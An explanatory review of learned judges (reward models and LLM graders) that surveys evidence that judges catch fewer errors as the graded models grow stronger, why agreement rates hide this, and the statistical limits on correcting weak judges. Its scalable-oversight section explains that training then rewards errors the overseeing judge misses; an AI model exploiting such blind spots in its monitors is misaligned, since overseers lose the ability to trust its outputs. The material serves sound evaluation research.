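# Where learned judges fall behind the AI models they judge

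## What learned judges are and how to tell when they fall behind

A learned judge is a trained AI model that scores or compares the outputs of another AI model. Researchers call the model being judged the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others. Many papers use "generator" for the policy and "verifier" for the judge.

Developers turned to learned judges because the older ways of grading language models have limits. People can grade almost anything, but they are slow and expensive, and they often disagree with one another. Programmatic checks involve no learned judgement. They match a final answer against the known one, run unit tests on code, or pass a proof through a formal proof checker. These checks are cheap and repeatable, but nobody knows how to write one for sound advice or a good summary. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*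 (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes language models as a third option. They can apply written grading instructions to open-ended work much faster than people can, and developers now use their verdicts to compare models, to reward them during training and to filter synthetic training data.

As policies improve, a judge that once graded them well may begin to grade them badly. This is hard to detect because the most commonly reported measure of a judge can rise while the judge gets worse at catching errors.

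### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model is a model that gives each output a numerical score. It learns from preference pairs. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out, each training example holds a prompt and two outputs, one marked "chosen" and one "rejected". The marks may come from people, from a known correct answer or from another language model. Training then fits the scores to the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for preferences from 1952. In words, the chance that a rater prefers output A to output B depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. In symbols, with r(A) and r(B) for the two scores on the same prompt:

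P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. The training loss for each pair is log(1 + exp(r(rejected) − r(chosen))). This is close to zero when the chosen output scores much higher, and it grows roughly linearly with the gap when the rejected output scores higher.

Only the differences between a reward model's scores matter, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. A score of 3 therefore does not mean that an output is correct, or even good. Getting a yes-or-no verdict requires a cut-off, and choosing it well requires outputs with known labels. The scores also reflect the raters' preferences, which match the truth only as far as the raters could judge it.

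An LLM judge gives its verdict in words, either as a written critique with a grade or as a bare "correct" or "incorrect". Some LLM judges are ordinary language models with a grading prompt, and others have been fine-tuned, or trained further, on examples of grading. The name "LLM-as-a-judge" goes back to *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023), which found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. A standard LLM judge sees only the output and whatever context comes with it, such as the question and perhaps a rubric. You et al. contrast this with newer agentic judges, which can run code or look up facts before they decide.

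A pairwise judge sees two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie, while a single-answer judge grades one output by itself. Zheng and colleagues noted drawbacks in both. In pairwise judging, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, and many judges favour whichever answer comes first. When the researchers swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases. Single-answer grades avoid the ordering problem, but they can miss small differences between answers and are likely to shift when the judge model changes.

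A judge may also work with or without a reference answer, meaning a known correct answer or solution. In mathematics this makes a large difference. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked directly but misjudged after reading other models' wrong answers. In a small test on ten maths questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. GPT-4 is an old model and twenty trials are few, but the distinction still matters, because a problem that nobody has solved yet has no reference answer to give the judge.

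### What developers use judges for

One use of learned judges is to train other models. The model being trained, called the policy, writes outputs, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely. When the scores come from a reward model fitted to human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers tend to keep programmatic checks where they have them. The recipe in *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of frontier models, uses LLM judges for the completeness and style of written reports, and ordinary programs for citation formatting and for reasoning exercises with an exact answer. Its developers calibrate the judges against the preferences of subject experts, but it isn't practical to bring the experts back each time a prompt or rubric changes.

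Developers also use judges to choose among samples. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N outputs from the policy and keeps the one the judge scores highest. A looser version keeps every output the judge accepts.

The remaining use is evaluation, where a judge grades a policy's outputs on a fixed set of prompts and the developer reports the share that pass or that break a safety rule. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) points out that these figures inform decisions about which models to release. Yet most evaluation pipelines treat the verdicts as ground truth or apply rough fixes, such as asking the judge several times. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), they do not explicitly model the judge's uncertainty.

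When a judge accepts a wrong output, the effect depends on how the judge is being used. In training, the policy learns to produce more outputs like it. In best-of-N sampling, the wrong output may go straight to the user, and in an evaluation it inflates the policy's score.

### Measures of a judge

Suppose a judge accepts or rejects single outputs on tasks where researchers know the truth. Three numbers then describe how judge and policy meet, here in the notation of Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*:

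- b is the policy's success rate, the share of its outputs that are correct.
- p is the true positive rate, the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts.
- q is the true negative rate, the share of wrong outputs that the judge rejects.

The agreement rate is the share of all outputs on which the verdict matches the truth:

agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

This is a weighted average of p and q, with weights set by the policy's success rate. When a policy is nearly always right, b is close to 1 and the second term is close to 0, so the agreement rate is close to p regardless of q. A judge could then miss every error and still have a high agreement rate. Yet Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) observe in *Catching One in Five* that reports on LLM judges almost always give agreement with human ratings and leave out the share of real defects that the judge catches.

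Balanced accuracy removes the weighting by taking the plain average, (p + q)/2, so it does not depend on how often the policy succeeds, and a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. Collot and colleagues, most of them at Meta, give an example from safety testing in which 8.3% of 1,000 outputs were violations. A strict judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly cleared 85% of the harmless outputs. A lenient judge caught 57% and cleared 92%. The lenient judge scores higher on plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, even though it misses far more of the violations the test was meant to catch. The strict judge scores higher on balanced accuracy, 81% to 75%.

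Cohen's kappa takes a different route and corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance)

Here "chance" is how often the verdicts would match the truth if the judge accepted the same share of outputs, a, but picked them at random. It equals ba + (1 − b)(1 − a). Kappa is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that matches the truth only as often as chance.

Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges, including frontier models of early 2026, and found that 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of human preference judgements on chat answers, corresponded to a chance-corrected agreement (kappa) of only about 0.48. Chance probably does not explain the whole gap. If the three labels (A, B or tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be about a third, and 85% agreement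 would give a kappa near 0.78. The raw figure excludes comparisons that people scored as ties, while the kappa appears to include them, so the two numbers may not describe quite the same task.

Pairwise tests, in which a judge picks the better of two outputs, avoid much of this trouble. When the order is random, half the right verdicts are "A" and half are "B", so a judge gains nothing by favoring one position, and Collot and colleagues consider plain accuracy suitable there. But the outputs in such a test may not resemble those of a newer policy. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026), judges trained on pairs of answers from older, weaker models did worse on pairs from newer, stronger ones.

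### A judge that looks better as it gets worse

In an example with invented but realistic numbers, one judge evaluates a weak policy and a strong policy. The judge accepts 95% of each policy's correct outputs. It rejects 70% of the weak policy's wrong outputs but only 20% of the strong policy's.

| | Weak policy | Strong policy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy success rate (b) | 50% | 90% |
| True positive rate (p) | 95% | 95% |
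| True negative rate (q) | 70% | 20% |
| Agreement rate | 82.5% | 87.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 57.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | about 0.18 |
| Agreement from accepting everything | 50% | 90% |

Of 1,000 outputs from the weak policy, 500 are correct and 500 are wrong. The judge accepts 475 of the correct ones and rejects 350 of the wrong ones, so 825 of its verdicts are right. Of 1,000 outputs from the strong policy, 900 are correct and 100 are wrong. The judge accepts 855 of the correct ones and rejects 20 of the wrong ones, so 875 of its verdicts are right. Agreement rises by five percentage points because more of the outputs are correct, and the judge accepts 95% of correct outputs from either policy. A developer who tracked only agreement would conclude that the judge had improved, even though the share of wrong outputs it rejects fell from 70% to 20%.

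Accepting all of the strong policy's outputs would give the right verdict on 900 of them, 25 more than the judge gets right. The judge rejects 65 outputs, and 45 of those are correct.

A judge can fall behind a policy in two ways, and this one has done both. It falls behind on agreement when its agreement rate, bp + (1 − b)q, drops below the policy's own success rate, b. This happens exactly when (1 − b)q is smaller than b(1 − p), meaning that the judge rejects more correct outputs than wrong ones. A judge falls behind on error detection when q, the share of the policy's errors it catches, falls as the policy improves.

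A judge can fall behind on agreement without getting worse at detecting errors, and it can get worse at detecting errors without falling behind on agreement. Had the judge kept its 70% detection rate, it would still have fallen behind on agreement once the policy's success rate passed about 93%, because errors had become so rare that the judge's false alarms, at a 5% rate, outnumbered the errors it caught. If instead the policy improves from 50% to 70% while the detection rate q drops from 70% to 40%, agreement is 78.5%, still above the policy's 70%, but the judge misses 60% of errors, up from 30%. The loss of error detection is more worrying, since a judge can fall behind on agreement without having changed at all.

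Kappa also changes with the policy's success rate. Collot and colleagues warn that it can fall towards zero when one kind of output is rare, even if the judge handles that kind well. That effect is small in this example. With q held at 70%, the strong policy would give a kappa of about 0.61, so nearly all of the fall from 0.65 to 0.18 comes from the drop in detection.

The damage shows up when someone uses the judge as a filter. Keeping only the outputs it accepts raises the weak policy's success rate from 50% to 76%, but raises the strong policy's only from 90% to 91.4%, which hardly justifies the extra computation. Fewer errors get through with the strong policy, 80 per thousand outputs compared with 150, but mainly because the policy makes fewer errors. About 31% of the strong policy's outputs that the judge rejects are wrong, compared with 10% of its outputs overall, so a human reviewer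 could still start with the rejected ones.

Real judges show the same pattern. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models grade one another's solutions without reference answers. On mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, but 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Both models were given the same set of problems, so the drop did not come from giving the stronger model a harder set.

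*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on AI feedback on students' programs and found them close to the strong-policy column. Most of the judges accepted over 96% of valid feedback and caught under 25% of invalid feedback, and only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge exactly at those limits would agree with the human experts about 91% of the time, while one that accepted everything would agree 92.5% of the time. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, also found a lean towards acceptance. Roughly 60–65% of the mistakes by its three best judges were accepting wrong answers rather than rejecting right ones.

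A judge with high agreement can also rank policies incorrectly. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with agreement rate r may overstate or understate a policy's success rate by as much as 1 − r. In the worst case it overstates one policy's rate and understates another's, so the ranking is guaranteed to be correct only if the true rates differ by more than 2(1 − r), or 25 percentage points at 87.5% agreement. Leading models often differ by a few points at most, and guaranteeing their ranking would then require agreement above 99% for every model in the comparison. Real judges may do better than this worst case, but the agreement rate alone is not enough to tell.

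### The link to scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the search for methods by which weaker overseers, human or AI, can supervise stronger AI systems. Many proposals place a learned judge between the human and the strong system to train or check that system. These proposals depend on q more than on any other number, because the overseer's purpose is to catch errors. If q falls as the policy improves, training rewards the errors the judge misses, while an agreement rate computed on the policy's outputs may still rise.

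Developers can detect the problem with human labels, which let them measure p and q directly. Scalable oversight is meant to reduce the need for such labels, but Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge no more accurate than the policy can at best halve the number of true labels an evaluation needs.

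## Why a stronger model is harder to judge

A judge can go wrong because the problem is hard, because the policy's mistakes are subtle, or because the judge lacks the skill to follow the work. In ordinary use these all change together, since developers give newer models harder problems and often a newer judge. Zhou and colleagues designed their study to vary them separately, so it is the most direct evidence so far on why error detection falls as policies improve.

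### Varying the problem, the policy and the judge

The study used 15 models, each as both policy and judge. Fourteen were open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was OpenAI's GPT-4o. All date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind the best models of late 2026. Of the problems, 2,347 were in mathematics and ranged from grade-school exercises to competition questions. Another 1,196 came from MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice test of knowledge in 14 disciplines, and 901 tested reasoning in natural language, such as whether a conclusion follows from a short passage.

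Every problem had a known answer, which the judges did not see. Each policy attempted each problem 64 times, and its pass rate on that problem was the share of correct attempts. A problem's difficulty score, d, is the average pass rate across the 15 models, so a high score means an easy problem. Each judge then graded eight attempts by each policy at each problem, writing out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Half of the eight attempts were correct where possible.

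The difficulty score depends on the pool of models. A problem with d = 0.2 may be easy for a 2026 frontier model, so "hard" here means hard for the models in the study.

### Hard problems make judges reject correct answers

In all three domains, the share of correct answers that judges accepted (the true positive rate) fell steadily from the easiest quarter of problems to the hardest. The share of incorrect answers they rejected (the true negative rate) showed no consistent trend. Difficulty by itself therefore made judges too harsh rather than too lenient.

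The judges' written reasoning suggests why. A judge without a reference answer tends to work out its own answer and compare the model's answer with it. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with five balls of different colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the question is how likely the two bags are to end up with the same contents. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which have the colour Alice sent, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Only 7.5% of the models' attempts at this problem were correct, but Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got it right. GPT-4o, as the judge, also counted two favourable balls out of six, but then gave the probability as 1/5 and rejected the correct answer.

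To see how common this is, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's verdicts on samples of 5,000 correct answers at each level of difficulty. On hard problems, it found a mistake in the judge's own solution in 39.1% of the false rejections. The rest may have had other causes, or mistakes that GPT-4.1-mini missed. Some false rejections may also come from the answer key. One problem states that platypuses are mammals and asks whether they are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", presumably because no premise rules out being both. Qwen2.5-72B rejected "uncertain" in favor of "no", and this counted as an error.

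On the hardest language problems, judges did worse than a coin toss. This can happen when a judge compares the policy's answer with its own and the question has few options. Suppose there are three options and the judge always picks a wrong one, so it rejects every correct answer. If the policy's wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, half of them match the judge's choice, and the judge rejects only the other half. Its balanced accuracy is then (0 + 50%)/2, or 25%. In mathematics, wrong answers can take any value, so such matches are rarer.

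The same kind of false rejection occurs with 2026 models. In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Shu (2026) had seven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, write short programs for a panel of seven other models to judge. One task was to count the n-digit numbers that start or end with 1. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly used the formula 18 × 10^(n−2) for n above 1, and its program passed the full test suite. The panel rejected it by four votes to three, and one of the four, Qwen3-Max-Preview, relied on its own mistaken derivation. The panel's majority was right on 82% of 3,241 programs, and its mistakes leaned towards rejecting correct code.

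### Strong policies make errors that look right

Policy strength had the opposite effect. Stronger policies made judges slightly better at accepting correct answers and much worse at rejecting wrong ones. In mathematics, the share of wrong answers that Qwen2.5-72B rejected fell from 68% to 17%, and the rate fell for nearly every judge in all three domains. Harder problems do not explain the decline, because Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every policy had failed at least once and compared one wrong answer from each policy. The true positive rate was mostly above 0.7 for the weakest policies and approached 1 for the strongest.

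Two cases show the difference. Two people each pick a number at random from the first six primes (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), and the question is how likely the sum is to be even. The sum is even if both pick odd primes (25 of the 36 combinations) or both pick 2 (one combination), so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18.

Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, then added up all of them, including the one it had just called odd, and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B, as the judge, noticed the contradiction, worked out the correct answer, 13/18, and rejected the solution. On the same problem, GPT-4o missed early on that two 2s also make an even sum, but its later steps followed consistently and led to 25/36. The same judge checked this solution step by step, found each step sound and accepted it. The judge could solve the problem, as its verdict on Llama's solution shows, but GPT-4o's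 consistent solution didn't lead it to work out the answer itself.

A larger check supports this reading. GPT-4.1-mini searched 98,782 wrong answers for surface errors, which were contradictions, basic slips in arithmetic or facts, and missing final answers. These errors became less common as policies got stronger. But GPT-4.1-mini is itself a learned judge, so if strong policies' errors are harder for judges to detect, it may have missed more of them too.

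Telling the judge to solve the problem before grading, or to grade step by step, did not remove the decline. Qwen3-235B, a much larger judge, showed the same pattern, as did two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict, although these two models' error detection did not seem to fall as far.

A judge is less useful as a filter for a stronger model's answers because it detects fewer of the mistakes. On mathematics problems with d between 0.7 and 0.8, Gemma2-27B led the smaller Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the lead shrank to 2.5 points, because GPT-4o could remove more of the smaller model's mistakes.

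Programmatic checks can have the same problem. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) measured the share of wrong programs for HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, that passed the original tests but failed a more thorough set. The share rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early chat model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, ranking by skill gave almost the same order as ranking by undetected errors. A strong model's wrong program may fail only in a rare case that a short test suite leaves out.

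### Some of the decline is leniency

A judge that accepts more correct answers and more wrong ones may have become more lenient without losing its ability to tell them apart. Strong models write better-looking answers, both right and wrong, which can raise the scores of both.

A developer can test this with reward models by moving the cut-off score. Iyengar compared wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. With a fixed cut-off, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the larger model. Iyengar then set a separate cut-off for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With these cut-offs, only 9 of the 19 reward models accepted more wrong answers from the larger model, about what chance would give.

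This is good news for reward models, but the test covers only one pair of policies from 2024, and resetting the cut-off requires a sample of the new policy's answers with known labels. An LLM judge that replies only "correct" or "incorrect" has no cut-off to reset. Part of the decline that Zhou and colleagues found may still be due to leniency, since their judges' true positive rates rose as their true negative rates fell.

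### Judges trained on older models' answers

Pairwise tests remove most of the effect of leniency, because the judge cannot accept both answers. Singh and colleagues used such a test to measure how well fine-tuned judges keep up with newer policies. They sorted nine open-weight models into a weak and a strong group by their success on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems. The four weak models, such as Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, while the five strong ones, such as Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B, solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained one correct and one wrong answer from the same model.

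The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges, using three training methods for each. All nine judges trained on weak models' answers did 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points worse on strong models' answers. Training on strong models' answers instead raised every judge's accuracy on those answers, by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

These losses are much smaller than a fall from 68% to 17%. The pairwise format probably explains part of the difference, and the modest gap between the two groups of policies may also contribute. The strong group would count as weak today, and the study does not show how the loss grows as the gap widens.

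Updating a judge did little harm to its grading of older models. Judges trained on strong models' answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher on pairs of weak models' answers than judges trained on weak models' answers. Developers can also keep the old judge and train it further on new answers. For the three judges tested this way, the drop in score from weak to strong answers shrank from 5.5 points to 2.9, from 1.6 to 0.4, and from 3.2 to 0.8.

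Judges often did worse on questions missing from their training data than on new policies' answers to familiar questions, by as much as 10.2 points. A developer who moves to a stronger policy and a harder set of questions at the same time may face both problems.

### Judging skill follows solving skill, but only loosely

If a strong policy's errors are hard to see, the obvious remedy is a stronger judge, and this works when averaged over all problems. Zhou and colleagues found that models that were better at solving problems had higher balanced accuracy as judges.

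The correlation between solving and judging was strongest on problems of medium difficulty, where it was above 0.9, and nearly disappeared on hard ones. Among mathematics problems with d between 0.2 and 0.3, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both judged with a balanced accuracy of about 70%. The two skills also differed on very easy problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B could both solve nearly all of them, but their accuracy as judges differed by about ten points. A judge that can find the right answer may still judge wrongly if it doesn't compare that answer with the one it was given, as happened with the primes.

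A better judge also helped least when the policy was strong. In mathematics, GPT-4o filtered weak policies' answers much better than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the difference shrank as policies improved, and neither judge raised the strongest policy's success rate by more than about ten points. In language reasoning, both judges caught fewer than half of the strongest policy's errors, and Qwen2.5-7B caught more of them than GPT-4o.

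In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models on nine benchmarks and found the same general link between solving and judging. They also found that the benefit of a judge depends on the type of task. A judge can add a lot on Sudoku, because checking a completed puzzle takes far less work than solving one. Judges improved results less on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

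Newer studies also find that a model's skill at producing solutions can differ from its skill at judging them. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested small language models on command-line tasks. With enough attempts, they came closer to matching GLM-5.2, a much larger model, at producing a successful solution, but they remained worse at picking it out. Small judges achieved 22% to 47% of the possible improvement over a random pick, while GLM-5.2 achieved 52% to 74%. A frontier model can have a similar weakness. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 made relatively few reasoning and structural errors in its own mathematical proofs but overlooked many such errors in other proofs. Frontier judges can also have only a modest advantage. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), smaller open models came within about 10% of frontier models in balanced accuracy.

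### Judges and policies make some of the same mistakes

A judge that compares answers will miss an error if it makes the same one. Consider only the problems that the policy gets wrong. Let s be the share of these that the judge can solve, and let m be the chance that, when the judge is wrong too, it gives the same wrong answer as the policy. A judge that accepts an answer only when it matches its own then has a true negative rate of

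q = 1 − (1 − s)m

Suppose s is 40%. If both models guessed at random among three wrong options, m would be one third and the judge would catch 80% of errors. If m were 60%, the judge would catch 64%.

The higher figure is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figure was 42%, where random choice would give about 13%. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, since any model is more likely to choose a plausible wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%,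 below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

More capable models share more of their mistakes. Kim and colleagues found this even after accounting for models from the same company. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, using a measure called CAPA. CAPA has the same form as Cohen's kappa but compares two models' answers with each other, so accurate models do not count as similar just because both are often right.

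The chance term is the agreement two independent models with the same accuracies would reach. Observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that favour different wrong options count as disagreeing. The researchers divided 130 open-weight models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. On both benchmarks, CAPA was higher among the more accurate models. Harder questions raised it only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend, and the cause is unknown.

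Judges also tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions and found this pattern even after allowing for each model's accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 between similarity and score. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the smaller Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%. These correlations don't prove that similarity causes the higher scores, and CAPA, the similarity measure, covers only multiple-choice answers.

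Lu and colleagues found that stronger solvers were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. One reason may be that newer models already check their work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. A similar model would probably also miss the errors that remain after this checking, so a judge from another family is the better choice.

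Shared mistakes probably don't explain the whole loss of detection. In the formula, q cannot fall below s, because a judge that compares answers rejects every wrong answer to a problem it can solve. Qwen2.5-72B solved about 40% of mathematics problems even where the average model solved only 20% to 30%. Yet its true negative rate on Qwen3-32B's errors was 17%, which suggests that it often accepted a convincing solution without comparing it with one of its own.

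Direct comparisons, in which one judge grades weaker and stronger policies on the same problems, still cover only models from 2025 or earlier. Most of the evidence on 2026 models is about how often different judges make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that frontier judges were more accurate than open-weight ones on RewardBench, a set of preference pairs, but their errors overlapped more. The average correlation between the errors of frontier judges from different companies was 0.42.

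Such overlap makes a panel much less informative. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, they carry about as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a φ of 0.39 for a panel of nine, making it equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Mixing strong and weak judges can help. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, adding five open-weight judges to six frontier judges raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8, although more independent evidence did not always make the majority vote more accurate.

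Judges' errors may overlap less when the judges apply detailed written criteria. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding work. GPT-5.4 was strict about coding, often treating optional conditions as requirements, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. The overlap may still be greater than chance. If the figures give the share of two judges' combined errors that both judges made, independent judges that are each wrong 15% of the time would overlap by about 8%.

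## The statistical limit on a judge weaker than the model

A judge that makes mistakes can still reduce the amount of human labeling needed if a developer knows how large the mistakes are. People label a small sample of the policy's outputs, and the developer measures the judge's errors on that sample and uses them to correct its scores on thousands of other outputs. Dorner and colleagues showed that once a judge has fallen behind a policy on agreement, this method can save at most half the labels, however many outputs the judge scores.

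### Correcting a biased judge

Judge bias is the success rate that a judge reports minus the policy's true success rate. Wrong outputs that the judge accepts push it up, and correct outputs that the judge rejects push it down:

judge bias = (1 − b)(1 − q) − b(1 − p)

In the earlier two-policy example, the judge's estimated success rate is 62.5% for the weak policy, whose true rate is 50%, and 93.5% for the strong policy, whose true rate is 90%. The bias is 12.5 points for the weak policy and 3.5 for the strong one, so a 40-point lead looks like 31 points. A bias that was the same for every policy would leave rankings intact.

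Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method from 2023, removes this bias. It needs true labels for a small random sample of outputs, and judge scores for both that sample and a much larger one:

estimate = average true label + λ × (judge's average on the large sample − judge's average on the small sample)

Suppose people label 200 of the strong policy's outputs and find 176 correct, or 88%. The judge accepts 92% of those 200 but 93.5% of another 10,000 outputs. The small sample was probably a little worse than usual, so with λ = 1 the estimate rises by 1.5 points to 89.5%. The judge's leniency doesn't bias this estimate, because on average it raises both acceptance rates by the same amount.

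The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge. A poor judge adds noise, and a smaller λ keeps most of that noise out of the estimate. With plenty of judge scores, the best λ is about 0.69 for the weak policy and 0.22 for the strong one. At the best λ, the estimate is never less precise than one from the labels alone.

### How much a judge can add

The gain depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the truth across the policy's outputs. With unlimited judge scores, n labels give as narrow a confidence interval as n/(1 − ρ²) labels would without a judge. The larger number is the effective sample size, as defined in *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). For the same precision, the judge therefore reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction ρ², a rule of thumb that also appears in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026).

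The judge's scores can account for a share ρ² of the variation in whether outputs are correct. The rest can be estimated only from labels, so adding more judge scores eventually stops helping. Dorner and colleagues also prove that, for accept-or-reject verdicts, no other unbiased method can beat this limit using only the verdicts and labels and not the content of the prompts.

For such verdicts, with a for the share of outputs the judge accepts,

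ρ² = b(1 − b)(p + q − 1)² / (a(1 − a))

For the weak policy (b = 0.5, p = 0.95, q = 0.7), ρ² is about 0.45 and the factor 1/(1 − ρ²) is about 1.8. With the judge, a developer would need about 550 labels instead of 1,000. For the strong policy (b = 0.9, p = 0.95, q = 0.2), ρ² is about 0.03 and the developer would still need 967. If the judge still caught 70% of errors, about 630 labels would be enough, so most of the loss comes from the drop in the share of errors it catches.

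### Why the limit is a factor of two

The main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half for any judge whose agreement rate is at least 50% and no higher than the policy's success rate.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt prove this with calculus, case by case, but a shorter argument also works. The judge sorts the outputs into an accepted pile and a rejected pile. Because the judge has fallen behind on agreement, at least half of the rejected pile is correct. At least half of the accepted pile must be correct too, or the agreement rate would be below 50%.

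If a share x of a pile is correct, the variance of the true labels in that pile is x(1 − x). Since x is at least one half, this is at least half of 1 − x, the share of the pile that is wrong. Across both piles, the variance that remains after the judge's verdict is therefore at least half the policy's failure rate, or (1 − b)/2. Before the verdict it was b(1 − b). Dividing one by the other gives

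1 − ρ² ≥ 1/(2b)

The effective sample size can therefore grow by a factor of at most 2b, which is never more than two. For a policy that succeeds 90% of the time, the limit is 1.8. To reach it, a judge would have to reject all 100 errors in 1,000 outputs and exactly 100 correct outputs. The judge in the example rejects only 65 outputs and accepts 80 of the errors, so its factor is 1.03.

A judge can agree with the truth at a high rate and still save no labels. If the strong policy is correct 90% of the time, a judge that accepts 90% of its outputs at random agrees with the truth 82% of the time and reports the right success rate. It saves no labels because its verdicts carry no information about which outputs are correct, and the developer would need labels to find out that the reported rate was right.

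### When better models get lower scores

Without correction, a weaker judge can rank stronger models in exactly the wrong order. Suppose a judge that is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions grades three models by comparing their answers with its own. The models' true accuracies are 85%, 90% and 95%, and all three are right wherever the judge is right. When a model is right and the judge is wrong, the judge marks the model's answer wrong. When both are wrong, the judge marks the model's answer right, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer and both gave it. The 85% model therefore scores 80 + 15 = 95%, the 90% model scores 90%, and the 95% model scores 85%.

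Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal happens for any set of such strictly better models on two-option questions. In this case, the judge catches none of the errors, and correction can increase the effective sample size by at most 12.5%.

They illustrate the reversal on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, using GPT-4's answers as the key, 84% of which were correct. The models ranked were GPT-4 itself, Claude Sonnet, two invented models made by correcting enough of Claude's mistakes to add 5 and 10 points, and a perfect model that was always right. GPT-4's key ranked them in the exact reverse of their true order, with GPT-4 first and the perfect model last.

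Real models are rarely strictly better than one another, so the effect is usually milder. When the ten best models on a July 2024 leaderboard were ranked using answers from Llama-3-70B, which was 79% accurate, the order changed a great deal but did not reverse. An answer key with random errors left the order almost unchanged, even though it was only 60% accurate. How often a judge errs matters less for rankings than whether it makes the same mistakes as the models it judges.

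### Gains in practice

The measured gains were mostly smaller than the theorem allows. On MMLU, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3-70B as judges, the factor stayed below two except when the strongest judges graded Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model. It was often well below two even when the judge was somewhat better than the model it graded. On MT-Bench, the factor for GPT-4 came close to two for some models but never reached it.

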